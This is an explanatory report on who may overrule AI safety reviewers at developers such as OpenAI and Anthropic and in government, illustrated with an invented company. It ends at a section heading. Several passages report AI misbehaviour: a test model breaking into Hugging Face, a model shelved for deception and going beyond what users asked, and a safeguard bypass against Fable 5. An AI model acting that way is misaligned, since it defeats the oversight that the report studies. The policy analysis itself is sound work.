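# When generalist leadership may overrule specialist safety reviewers inside AI developers

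## How a safety objection reaches the people who decide

AI developers employ specialists to judge whether each new model is safe enough to train further, use inside the company or release to the public. The specialists run tests, write up their findings and recommend for or against the next step. At most developers, the chief executive or someone the chief executive appoints reads the recommendation and makes the final decision.

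An executive who can overrule safety reviewers can weigh their findings against everything else the company has to do, and can keep research, security, sales and legal staff working to one plan. But that executive can also set aside the judgment of people who know more about a danger. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources and reported that many employees no longer believe the two companies can safely release their newest internal models. Some feared that executives would choose profit over safety. An Anthropic spokesperson answered that the company might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us", and OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

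A *specialist safety reviewer* is a person or team that assesses a model's dangers and safeguards and recommends for or against a proposed step. *Generalist leadership* means executives, or a central office, responsible for the whole organisation and not just for safety assessment. A chief executive with twenty years of experience in machine learning still counts as a generalist here, because the job also covers payroll, customers and data centres.

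Both groups work from a *safety framework*, the developer's published policy on which model capabilities require which safeguards, and who decides. Anthropic published the first one and eleven other companies have followed, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI. Frameworks typically set *capability thresholds*, levels of dangerous ability at which the developer must have stronger safeguards.

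### One release, from test to decision

Take an invented developer, Ferrier, that plans to release an invented model, Ferrier 4, on 12 May. (The figures about Ferrier are invented too.)

In March nine evaluators test whether the model can break into computer networks. They use a version that almost never refuses, because they want to know what the model could do for someone who had already got around its safeguards. OpenAI's testers do the same under the company's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). Ferrier 4 breaks into 29 of 40 practice networks without human help, which puts it over the threshold of 20 in Ferrier's framework. In a real case, OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* in September 2026 that its Astra model had reached "Critical", the highest cybersecurity threshold in the Preparedness Framework. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws and work out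 how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step.

Ferrier can still release a model that crosses a threshold if it shows that its safeguards are strong enough, so a second round of testing begins, this time on the safeguards. Ferrier has built a filter to block requests for help with hacking, but hired attackers get past it in 11 of 200 attempts. The engineers are building a better filter and need six weeks to finish it.

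The evaluators then write their report, which at OpenAI consists of two documents, one on the model's capabilities and one on the safeguards. The second sets out the ways severe harm could occur, how well each safeguard works, how much risk remains and where the evidence is thin. A more demanding form is the safety case, which other dangerous industries already use. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* defined safety cases as "comprehensive, structured, evidence-based arguments about risk" and described them as something the company was still building towards. The company also wanted structured safety documents before any further reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) on its most advanced models, so an objection can arise months before anyone considers a release date.

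Ferrier's reviewers can recommend release, ask for more tests, or find the safeguards too weak and propose conditions. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG), an internal group that recommends safeguards and release decisions to the company's leadership, has the same choices. Ferrier's reviewers find the safeguards too weak and recommend either delaying the release until 23 June, when the new filter will be ready, or releasing in May to 300 vetted customers only.

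The report goes to the executives, who have other papers to consider. The finance chief estimates that a six-week delay will cost $90 million. A rival will release a comparable model on 20 May. A hospital group has arranged staff training around the May date, and a bank urgently wants to use the model to find flaws in its own software, the same ability that alarmed the evaluators. The rival's release affects safety as well as sales, since attackers who cannot use Ferrier 4 may use the other model instead. OpenAI's framework allows for this argument. If the company can confirm that another developer has released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, it may adjust its own safeguards, provided it says so publicly, does not meaningfully add to the overall risk and stays more protective than the other developer.

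Ferrier's lawyers add that departing from a published framework may have legal consequences, because, as GovAI notes, these frameworks have become a basis for regulation in California, New York and the European Union. Directors may also have special duties. According to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), OpenAI's directors must consider only the company's mission when they make safety and security decisions, and may not consider stockholders' financial interests. OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman described a broader outlook in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*, writing that they look at AI development through "three overlapping lenses: commercial, national, and human". Leaders with that outlook will also weigh commercial questions, which a test on forty practice networks does little to answer.

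Ferrier's chief executive reads the report, questions the evaluators for an hour and keeps the May date, with no limit on customers. This is an *override*, a knowing decision to proceed despite a reviewer's recorded objection. It would not be an override if the evaluators had only complained informally, or if the chief executive had ordered a longer delay than they asked for.

The chief executive could do this because Ferrier has *advisory review*, which must take place but does not bind the decision-maker. If the reviewers had held a *veto*, they could have stopped the release, and leadership could not have overruled them lawfully or under company procedure. A "veto" that the chief executive can cancel by memo is only advisory review. *Escalation*, which can accompany either arrangement, means passing an unresolved disagreement to a higher or more independent body, such as the board of directors.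 It brings in people who have no launch date to meet, though they may know less about the model than those already involved.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) defines deployment decision protocols as the rules that determine whether, how and under what conditions a developer releases a system. Outside graders have started to score these rules. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer 75% for its go/no-go rules and 0% for naming an owner for each major risk. An evaluator at such a company may know what should happen after a bad test result but not who is responsible for objecting.

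### What resembles an override

Suppose instead that Ferrier's product team puts the model into a coding tool for customers in one country in April, while the evaluators are still testing. This is a *bypass*, which means proceeding without the review that the rules require. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* summarises a real allegation, from an investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz in The New Yorker, that Microsoft tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India in 2022 without clearance from the safety board it shared with OpenAI. OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test. That puts the case close to an override, because there was an objection as well as a missing clearance. Whether an act is a bypass also depends on the developer's rules. OpenAI's leadership may decide without the SAG's participation, so an act that breaks Ferrier's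 rules might be allowed at OpenAI.

A report's objection can also disappear before the report reaches the people who decide. Ferrier's head of research reads the draft and suggests changing "delay until 23 June" to "release with close monitoring". The 11 successful attacks move to an appendix. The chief executive receives a report that recommends release, and follows it. Reviewers may also soften a report themselves if they expect to lose, or if they want leadership to keep inviting them to meetings. Some pressure towards mild advice is proper. Under OpenAI's framework, the SAG should make its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. An outsider would struggle to tell whether a mild recommendation was well targeted or timid.

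A shortage of time can have a similar effect before anyone writes an objection, because evaluators will generally find fewer problems in a week than in two months. According to Windows Central's *OpenAI reportedly sent RSVPs for GPT-4o's launch party even before testing began*, OpenAI's safety team had less than a week to test that model in 2024. A company spokesman conceded that the launch was stressful for the team but denied that OpenAI had cut corners.

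Ferrier's leadership could also change the rule by raising the threshold from 20 practice networks to 30. Ferrier 4 broke into 29, so it would then fall below the threshold and need no special safeguards. The change may even be right if 20 was a guess from two years earlier. People disagreed about a similar change when OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in April 2025. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, told Fortune (2025) that downgrading deception seemed to him a mistake, while a safety researcher from outside OpenAI thought it reasonable to handle the risk through terms of service, partly because it is hard to test before release. A company can also change its rules while tightening its practice. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, described a rewrite that OpenAI announced alongside a pause in some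 training and new monitoring that added about 20% to computing costs.

Reorganising the reviewers is slower and harder to judge. Ferrier moves its nine evaluators into product teams, where each answers to a manager with a launch to deliver. All nine keep their jobs and go on testing, but nobody now writes the single report in which they would have recommended a delay. A dispute at OpenAI in August 2026 shows how differently people can describe the same reorganisation. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks and divided its work among senior staff in existing teams. OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said that the research leaders for each risk all reported to its head of safety, but it did not dispute that the work had been divided. OpenAI had also set up a new safety body in May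 2024 after dismantling an old one, according to *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees* (Morris, 2024).

All of this makes overrides hard to count. To show that one occurred, an investigator needs a reviewer's written objection and evidence that leadership read it and went ahead. Ferrier's override leaves both, but the bypass leaves no finished review. After the softening, the file contains a recommendation that leadership followed in full. After the rule change, reviewers and executives agree that the model is below the threshold. The reorganisation removes the person who would have objected. The number of recorded overrides is therefore a minimum, and a company may have none because its executives always heed objections or because its reviewers have stopped raising them.

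Evidence of the other routes tends to surface by accident. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy* repeats Farrow's allegation that Altman told OpenAI's board in late 2022 that a safety panel had approved features of an upcoming model. The discrepancy reportedly came out because Helen Toner, then a director, asked for the paperwork and found that the panel had not approved the most controversial features. EU guidance now requires developers to give their reasons for proceeding in their model reports, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, but those reasons need not include the name of anyone who wanted to stop.

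### Two ways to be wrong

Ferrier can release a dangerous model, or it can hold back a safe one. A simple calculation shows how reviewers and executives can disagree about which mistake looms larger without either being careless. Let *p* be the chance that a May release leads to a disaster that the six weeks' work would have prevented, *H* the cost of that disaster and *D* the cost of the delay. On expected cost alone, delay is worthwhile when

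*p* × *H* > *D*.

With *D* at $90 million and *H* at $10 billion, the break-even chance is 0.9%. The evaluators put *p* at 2%, for an expected loss of $200 million, and recommend delay. The chief executive trusts their tests but thinks most attackers will switch to the rival's model on 20 May whatever Ferrier does. On that view, delay would prevent far less harm, so *p* falls to 0.5%, the expected loss falls to $50 million, and release looks better.

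Each side is using information that the other lacks. But outsiders should be wary of the executive's version of the calculation. Ferrier itself bears the $90 million cost, while most of the $10 billion loss would fall on people outside the company, and a company that counts only its own losses will set *H* too low.

Reviewers see the danger of release more clearly than executives do because finding danger is their work and they watched the 11 attacks succeed. People will ask them why they cleared the model if it causes a disaster, but they lose little if it sits unused for six weeks. Executives hear about delay every day from customers, investors and sales staff. To them, the disaster is a small probability in a report, and each earlier launch that went well makes it look smaller. Several employees of leading developers told Mills that executives had lost touch with the severity of the risks.

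Specialists can miss danger as well. During testing in 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI was not running its new monitoring on the model at the time. Constantin reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do.

The opposite mistake, excessive caution, is harder to prove because an unreleased model has no public effects to examine. The usual example is GPT-2, which OpenAI called too dangerous to release publicly in 2019. Two students matched its performance a few months later, and the news site The Decoder treats the episode as evidence that safety warnings can serve as marketing. That judgment benefits from hindsight, as OpenAI could not have known in 2019 how little harm such a model would do. A harder case came in September 2026. *OpenAI Shelves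 Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reported that OpenAI had cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond what users had asked of it. If that caution was excessive, there may never be proof. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) approved of the decision based on the test results but objected to a private company making it.

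### An older case, and three answers

The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) is a White House office that reviews significant rules from US government agencies before publication and can send them back for reconsideration. It has done this since 1981, often knowing less about the subject than the agency's own scientists and engineers, so its record provides decades of evidence on the benefits and drawbacks of having a central office review specialists' judgments.

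There are three main views on who should prevail when Ferrier's evaluators say June and its chief executive says May. The first is that leadership should decide, because only leadership can weigh safety against the company's other duties and answer for the result. The second is that specialists should hold a veto, because people under commercial pressure will discount a danger they do not fully understand. The third is that leadership may overrule its reviewers only under conditions fixed in advance, such as written reasons and notice to the board.

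## Who has the last word at AI developers

The written rules at the largest AI developers already broadly follow the first of these answers, with safety staff recommending and senior people deciding. None of the frameworks discussed below lets the people who test a model stop its release against leadership's wishes. The companies differ in who stands between the testers and the chief executive, who can reverse a decision, and how much of a disagreement reaches the board or the public.

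### OpenAI's decision rules

OpenAI sets out its rules in an appendix to the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*. The framework covers "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as an outcome that kills or seriously injures thousands of people, or does economic damage running to hundreds of billions of dollars. A model that reaches the lower of the framework's two thresholds, High, needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches the higher threshold, Critical, also needs them during development.

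The final decision belongs to "OpenAI Leadership", meaning the chief executive or a designee. Leadership also appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) for one-year terms and picks its chair, who decides the group's position. A member who wants a second term therefore depends on the person whose plans SAG may have to oppose. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the members as internal safety leaders from across OpenAI, but the framework itself does not name them. *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*, published the same day as the framework, quotes a spokesperson as saying that SAG had worked under Sandhini Agarwal for two months.

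SAG has some authority of its own. It approves the threat models, which are written accounts of how a capability could lead to severe harm. If it is unclear whether the framework covers a model, SAG makes the final decision. It also reads the test results, judges whether the model has crossed a threshold, and can ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or testing by outside experts. In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how it meets its legal duties. It wrote there that it has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule that out.

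OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendations of the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), and it makes "all final decisions, including accepting any residual risks". This power could weaken the framework's firmest promises. OpenAI undertakes not to release a model with High capability until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and its guideline for a model with Critical capability is to halt development until the company has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. SAG assesses whether the safeguards are good enough, but the chief executive can reject its assessment, so these rules may bind the chief executive less than they appear to. If leadership overrode SAG, it would probably do so by finding that the risk was small enough, and the company could then say that it had followed its framework.

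Leadership can also change the framework. SAG reviews a proposed change and makes a recommendation, but leadership decides, as it does for a release. If Ferrier followed OpenAI's rules, its chief executive could raise the threshold from 20 practice networks to 30 against the reviewers' advice.

OpenAI added that SAG cannot "filibuster", so leadership may decide without it. There is a fair reason for this, since reviewers could otherwise effectively veto a release by never finishing their report. But the clause does not require leadership to wait any set time before deciding alone.

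### The board's right to reverse

OpenAI's board of directors can overrule the chief executive. Its Safety and Security Committee may review decisions and demand reports from leadership, and the board "may reverse a decision and/or mandate a revised course of action". OpenAI announced the committee in May 2024 and wrote in a February 2025 update on its voluntary commitments that the committee oversees major model releases (OpenAI, 2025).

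The board had the right to reverse decisions before the committee existed. The first version of the framework, which OpenAI (2023) adopted in December of that year, granted it in the same words. The 2025 version changed how the board would learn of decisions it might want to reverse. In 2023, OpenAI promised to give directors the relevant documents without their having to ask. A Preparedness team would send them a monthly report, and they would receive every case that SAG's chair forwarded to leadership. OpenAI would also consult directors about appointments to SAG, and they could ask for an independent audit of the test results. The 2025 version drops these promises and instead gives the committee "visibility into processes" and the power to require information as necessary.

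Directors cannot reverse a decision they do not know about. In late 2022 Helen Toner, then an OpenAI director, reportedly learned that a safety approval was missing only because she asked for the paperwork. Under OpenAI's 2023 rules, directors should have received documents of that kind without asking, but under the 2025 rules they would have to request them. OpenAI may still send its directors regular reports, and directors who receive every document may read few of them. But a published promise to send documents matters most when leadership would prefer to withhold one.

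Sending the board a copy of SAG's recommendations had also escalated its concerns automatically. If SAG recommended a delay and leadership went ahead anyway, directors would already have the recommendation. The 2025 appendix has no equivalent. A SAG member who thinks leadership has made a dangerous mistake can use the company's Raising Concerns Policy, as any employee can. But that policy is for possible violations of the framework and problems in carrying it out, so it may not cover a decision to overrule SAG.

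The 2023 version's limit on releases was also weaker than it looks. OpenAI could release only models with a risk score of "medium" or below after accounting for safeguards, but leadership made the final decision on changes to the scores, as it did on everything else in the process. To release a model with a "high" score, a chief executive would still have had to change the score, and the board would have seen the case for doing so. OpenAI also loosened its commitment to outside checks. In 2023 it wrote that independent third parties "will" audit its evaluations. In 2025 it promised outside testing where it judged that a release warranted it and good testers were available.

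The board's position also became stronger in October 2025, when OpenAI restructured as a public benefit corporation controlled by a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. OpenAI first had to satisfy the attorneys general of Delaware and California. Under the terms agreed with Delaware, the Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation's board and can require safeguards, including halting a release, even where OpenAI's own thresholds would allow the release.

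The committee's power to halt a release amounts to a veto over the chief executive, but it belongs to directors rather than the specialists who tested the model. The committee has technical knowledge, since its chair, Zico Kolter, is a professor at Carnegie Mellon University. It also has some distance from management. OpenAI announced in September 2024 that Altman was no longer a member, according to *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*. Its weakness is that its members depend on others to tell them what the tests found. Because they are not guaranteed a copy of SAG's objection, they could easily learn of it after the launch.

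### What staff and the public can see

OpenAI employees may ask for a summary of the test results and of SAG's recommendation, with some limits for highly sensitive information. An employee could therefore spot an override by comparing the recommendation with what the company did.

People outside the company get less information. For major releases, OpenAI has committed to publishing the scope of its testing, its evaluations in each category of risk and its reasons for the decision, along with a description of the safeguards if the model is beyond the High threshold. It may redact or summarise any of this. The commitment does not include SAG's recommendation, so someone who reads the system card, the safety report that accompanies a new model, can learn why OpenAI released the model without learning whether SAG advised against it.

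OpenAI's leadership does not have to answer the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) in writing. OpenAI commits to documenting the reports SAG receives and the group's decision and reasoning. It makes no similar commitment to document leadership's reasons for rejecting a recommendation, apart from the general account it publishes with the model. That account is written for the public and is meant to support a launch, so it is unlikely to contain a frank reply to a reviewer.

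### The rewrite announced in August 2026

OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was revising the framework again. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) noted that most of the document dated from 2023 and that models were now approaching or reaching the critical levels it described. OpenAI's own announcement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), covered monitoring, alignment and security but did not mention any change in who decides.

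The rewrite had apparently not replaced the April 2025 framework by mid-November 2026. OpenAI applied the old framework to Astra on 1 September, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, still uses the same tracked categories of danger and the same High and Critical levels. If so, leadership's right to decide had not changed.

One of the operating rules that OpenAI announced in August gives specialists more power. A monitoring system now watches training runs and evaluations in which the company's more capable models use tools. When it detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

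Under this rule, doubt is enough to stop the work, and nobody has to persuade the chief executive first. In a release decision, reviewers who have doubts can only make a recommendation, which leadership can reject. The rule is still narrower than a veto, since leadership could presumably order the work to resume. It is also easier to obey, because pausing a training run for an afternoon annoys some researchers, while Ferrier's six-week delay would have upset a hospital group, a bank and the finance chief.

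### Anthropic

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy makes the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) responsible for overseeing compliance. In the versions that applied in 2025, the RSO and the chief executive decided together whether to release a model. Staff first wrote a report on the model's capabilities, and a second on its safeguards if it needed stronger ones. They asked for criticism from inside the company and passed the file to the RSO and the chief executive. If the two chose to release the model, they had to share their decision and the reports with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead. The trust, whose members are outsiders with no financial stake in Anthropic, can elect a majority of the company's directors.

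If a release needs the agreement of both people, the RSO can in effect block it. Whether that gives specialists a veto depends on who holds the post. In 2024 Anthropic gave it to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. Kaplan understands the technology very well but also helps to run the company, so by this report's definition the RSO belongs at least partly to generalist leadership. An evaluator who found a danger would have to convince Kaplan to block the release.

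Anthropic's executives had less freedom than OpenAI's to change the rules. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could propose a change to the policy, but the board had to approve it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. An executive who wanted a higher threshold in time for a particular launch would have had to explain why to the board.

The third version of the policy, in February 2026, removed an implied commitment that reviewers could appeal to. Earlier versions implied that Anthropic would pause training or hold back a model if it could not put the required safeguards in place. Anthropic argued that if one developer stopped while others carried on with weaker protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. It committed instead to publishing regular Risk Reports, which assess the dangers of its models and the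 measures against them.

The argument resembles the one Ferrier's chief executive made about the rival's launch on 20 May, and it may well be correct in a particular case. But some competitor is nearly always close behind, so executives could make the same argument against almost any delay. Under the earlier policy, a reviewer could point to a missing safeguard and argue that the rules required a stop. Now the reviewer has to persuade leadership that stopping would make the world safer overall, and executives can claim to know as much about that as anyone. Anthropic can still hold a model back, as its spokesperson told Mills, but the decision now depends more on leadership's judgment.

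### Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI

The research nonprofit METR compared the published policies of a dozen companies in 2025. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists nine policies with capability thresholds, including Google DeepMind's, Microsoft's, Meta's and xAI's. These four policies differ in how they assign the final decision.

Google DeepMind relies on committees. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* of February 2025, a model that reaches a critical capability level can go on general release only after an appropriate corporate governance body finds the safety case adequate. The bodies named in the framework include the AGI Safety Council, led by company co-founder Shane Legg. Because these committees can block a general release, the arrangement is stronger on paper than SAG's advisory role. But they are management bodies, and the evaluators who build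 the safety case do not control them.

Microsoft's arrangement is closer to OpenAI's. Under Microsoft's February 2025 framework, staff send the test results and a recommendation to the executive officers responsible for the company's AI governance programme, or to their delegates, who make the final decision. The recommendation must cover the benefits of release as well as the risks. This makes the executives' task easier, but it also means staff must weigh their own warnings against the case for release before the executives see the file.

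Under Meta's framework, also from February 2025, research and product teams review the remaining risk, joined by reviewers from other disciplines as needed. A leadership team then considers that risk and can ask for more tests, require more safeguards or approve the release. xAI's framework of August 2025 provides for risk owners, who are each responsible for a particular danger. An evaluator therefore knows whom to approach, but the role does not by itself allow a risk owner to stop a release.

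### What the law requires

California, New York and the European Union all now regulate how large developers manage severe risks. None of them gives safety reviewers a veto.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026 and requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. The framework must describe the internal governance practices that ensure staff follow it, and how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively in-house. The legislature left each company to choose who reviews and who decides. A company that breaks its framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, about a ninetieth of what the six-week delay would have cost Ferrier.

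The law therefore enforces whatever decision rights a company has written down. Skipping a review can be a violation if the framework promises one, but overruling the reviewers usually isn't if the framework gives leadership the final say, as OpenAI's does. If a company's framework gave reviewers a veto, the company would be legally bound to respect it. That would make the veto more credible, but it would also give a cautious company lawyer a good reason to advise against including one.

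SB 53 does more to protect reviewers as employees. Its whistleblower rules cover staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, which is close to a definition of a specialist safety reviewer. A company may not retaliate against them for reporting a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk to the authorities or to a manager with power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and pass the reports to officers and directors at least every quarter. An overruled reviewer could use the channel to reach the board, but a quarterly report may come too late for a launch two weeks away.

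New York's RAISE Act also mainly requires developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The version the state legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after negotiating amendments that brought it closer to California's law. Even the original ban applied to the company as a whole and did not specify who inside it should judge whether a risk was unreasonable.

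The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI goes into the most detail about internal roles. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories should divide responsibility for severe risks among people who manage the risks, people who monitor them, people who check that the process works, and a body that oversees the rest, such as a board committee. They should also give these people enough resources and authority. Under the Code, signs of a healthy company include staff being able to challenge decisions about risk and risk assessors being independent enough to avoid bias. A signatory may go ahead with a model only if it judges the risks acceptable, but the Code does not require its assessors to agree with that judgment.

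OpenAI's response to these laws illustrates how little they change the final decision. The company's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers much smaller harms than the *Preparedness Framework*, including a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. In it, OpenAI commits not to release a model whose remaining risks exceed acceptable levels, and to document why it considers a released model's risks acceptable, drawing on SAG's recommendations. But for details of who decides on a release, the company refers readers to the appendix of the *Preparedness Framework*, which assigns the decision to the chief executive. OpenAI (2026) called the older framework "the foundation" of its approach when it announced the new one.

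The legal duties added some oversight. The directors of OpenAI Ireland, the subsidiary that provides the company's models in the EU, oversee severe risks for EU purposes. OpenAI must show any material change in the *Frontier Governance Framework* to them and to the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, and publish the change with its reasons within 30 days. The directors receive these changes "for oversight", which does not amount to a right to approve them. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG), executives and the general counsel are among those who can propose a change, and the legal department runs the process.

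The table gives the decision rules at each developer, with the date of the framework they come from.

| Developer and framework | Who recommends | Who decides on release | Who else has a say | Can specialist reviewers veto? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | SAG | The chief executive or a delegate | The board may reverse a decision; its safety committee may halt a release | No |
| Anthropic, 2025 versions | Staff who write the capability and safeguards reports | The chief executive and the RSO together | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust receive the decision before release | No, though the RSO can in effect block a release |
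| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Staff who prepare the safety case | An internal governance council | Several councils may be involved | No, though a council can refuse |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | Staff who assess the model | Executives in charge of AI governance, or their delegates | The company's ordinary management and board | No |
| Meta, February 2025 | Research and product teams, with other reviewers as needed | A leadership team | The company's ordinary management and board | No |
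| xAI, August 2025 | Owners of particular risks | Company leadership | The company's ordinary management and board | No |

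## Who has the last word on AI safety reviews in government

Governments also employ specialists who test AI models, and most of these testers, like Ferrier's evaluators, can only advise. Governments have written rules on who may skip a safety check for the AI they use themselves.

### Testing by agreement

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. The UK AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and the British government set it up as a research body, not a regulator. Both test companies' models by agreement with the companies. NIST's early agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave it access to major new models before and after release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*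 (2026). The agreements did not cover every leading developer or provide for public reporting of the results.

When the testers find a danger, they tell the company. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how both bodies attacked several early versions of the filters on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. They found a range of weaknesses, and Anthropic used the findings to improve the filters.

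This kind of access does not let the testers hold a model back. If the UK institute had got past Ferrier's filter, Ferrier's chief executive could still have released the model on 12 May. Government testers have one advantage over Ferrier's own evaluators in that Ferrier cannot move them into a product team, but it can stop sharing its models with them.

The testers' superiors can also limit what they publish. CAISI had published research on security flaws in models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, warning businesses that were considering using them. In June 2026 officials reportedly told it to stop publishing its evaluations. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarises reporting by the Wall Street Journal, names the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, as one of those officials. The Office of Senator Ted Budd's *Budd Calls for CAISI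 to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026) reproduces a letter in which Budd, a Republican, asked Cairncross and the president's science adviser to let CAISI publish where possible.

Nobody is reported to have rejected a CAISI finding, so this was not an override. There is also a reasonable case for some secrecy, because a detailed account of how a model breaks into networks could help attackers. But secrecy makes warnings easier for a company to ignore, because its customers will never read them.

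### The order of June 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June 2026. It set up a voluntary federal process for testing companies' models before release.

The process starts with classified tests of a model's cyberattack and cyberdefence capabilities. The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models", after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA, the government's cybersecurity agency. A participating developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

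Suppose Ferrier had taken part in the government testing process with Ferrier 4. The NSA Director would have decided whether the model was covered, using a threshold that Ferrier's evaluators might never see. Government testers could then have spent up to 30 days on it. Ferrier's chief executive would still have decided whether to release it, because the order rules out using the process to create a mandatory licence or clearance. The tests concern only cyber capabilities, so a model would not be covered because it could help someone make a dangerous pathogen.

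The order also moved responsibility away from the specialists who had been doing this work. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA lead the process, while the Commerce Department, acting through NIST, is only one of those they must consult. Some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing, according to reporting summarised by Gizmodo. CISA may not be well placed to take on this work. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, notes that the administration had cut CISA's staff by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials.

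The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA Director both sets the standard and judges whether a model meets it, with no outside expert to catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centres assess the models, because they do not depend on developers for money. Federal agencies would keep the final decision, so the centres would provide a second expert opinion but have no veto. Their assessments would also take up part of an already short review period. An earlier draft of the order reportedly allowed 90 days.

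Outsiders cannot check how the process works. The White House announced on 3 August that the framework was final, but *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reported that the White House had not disclosed the document, the tests or a starting date. *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026) reported that the White House had still not released the framework on 10 September.

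### The Commerce Secretary's power to stop a release

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government used export controls rather than the order to stop a release. Anthropic had released two versions of one model on 9 June. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of partners for defensive work. On 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter signed by Secretary Howard Lutnick, requiring a licence before any foreign person could access either version. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) called the step unprecedented. Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so it shut off both versions for everyone.

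Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the department impose a licence requirement on a single company immediately, without first proposing a rule or inviting comments. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) found the legal basis plausible but doubted that using a model over the internet counts as an export. Rozenshtein also criticised the letter for applying no stated standard, and argued that Congress should set standards and a process if the government is going to switch models on and off.

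Researchers at Amazon had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software flaws. The administration and Anthropic disagreed about how dangerous this was. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the bypass as minor. In one case the Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to write code exploiting a flaw, but Anthropic reported that every other model it tried could do the same, including much weaker ones. If that is right, shutting off Fable 5 denied attackers very little. Anthropic still trained a new filter, which it said blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked more harmless requests than before.

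Anthropic added that CAISI's researchers had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. That account came from the company under review, at a time when officials had reportedly told CAISI not to publish. If CAISI did think well of the old safeguards, then Commerce Secretary Lutnick stopped a model that his own department's specialists considered well protected. The generalist would then have been more cautious than the reviewers, the reverse of an override at a developer. However, the specialists may have formed their view only after the letter, and Lutnick may have had intelligence that they lacked.

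Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic failed to meet its commitments or circumstances changed. Meanwhile, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the government's request. A developer can lawfully refuse such a request, but refusing is harder just after the government has shut off a competitor's product.

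### Waivers for the government's own AI

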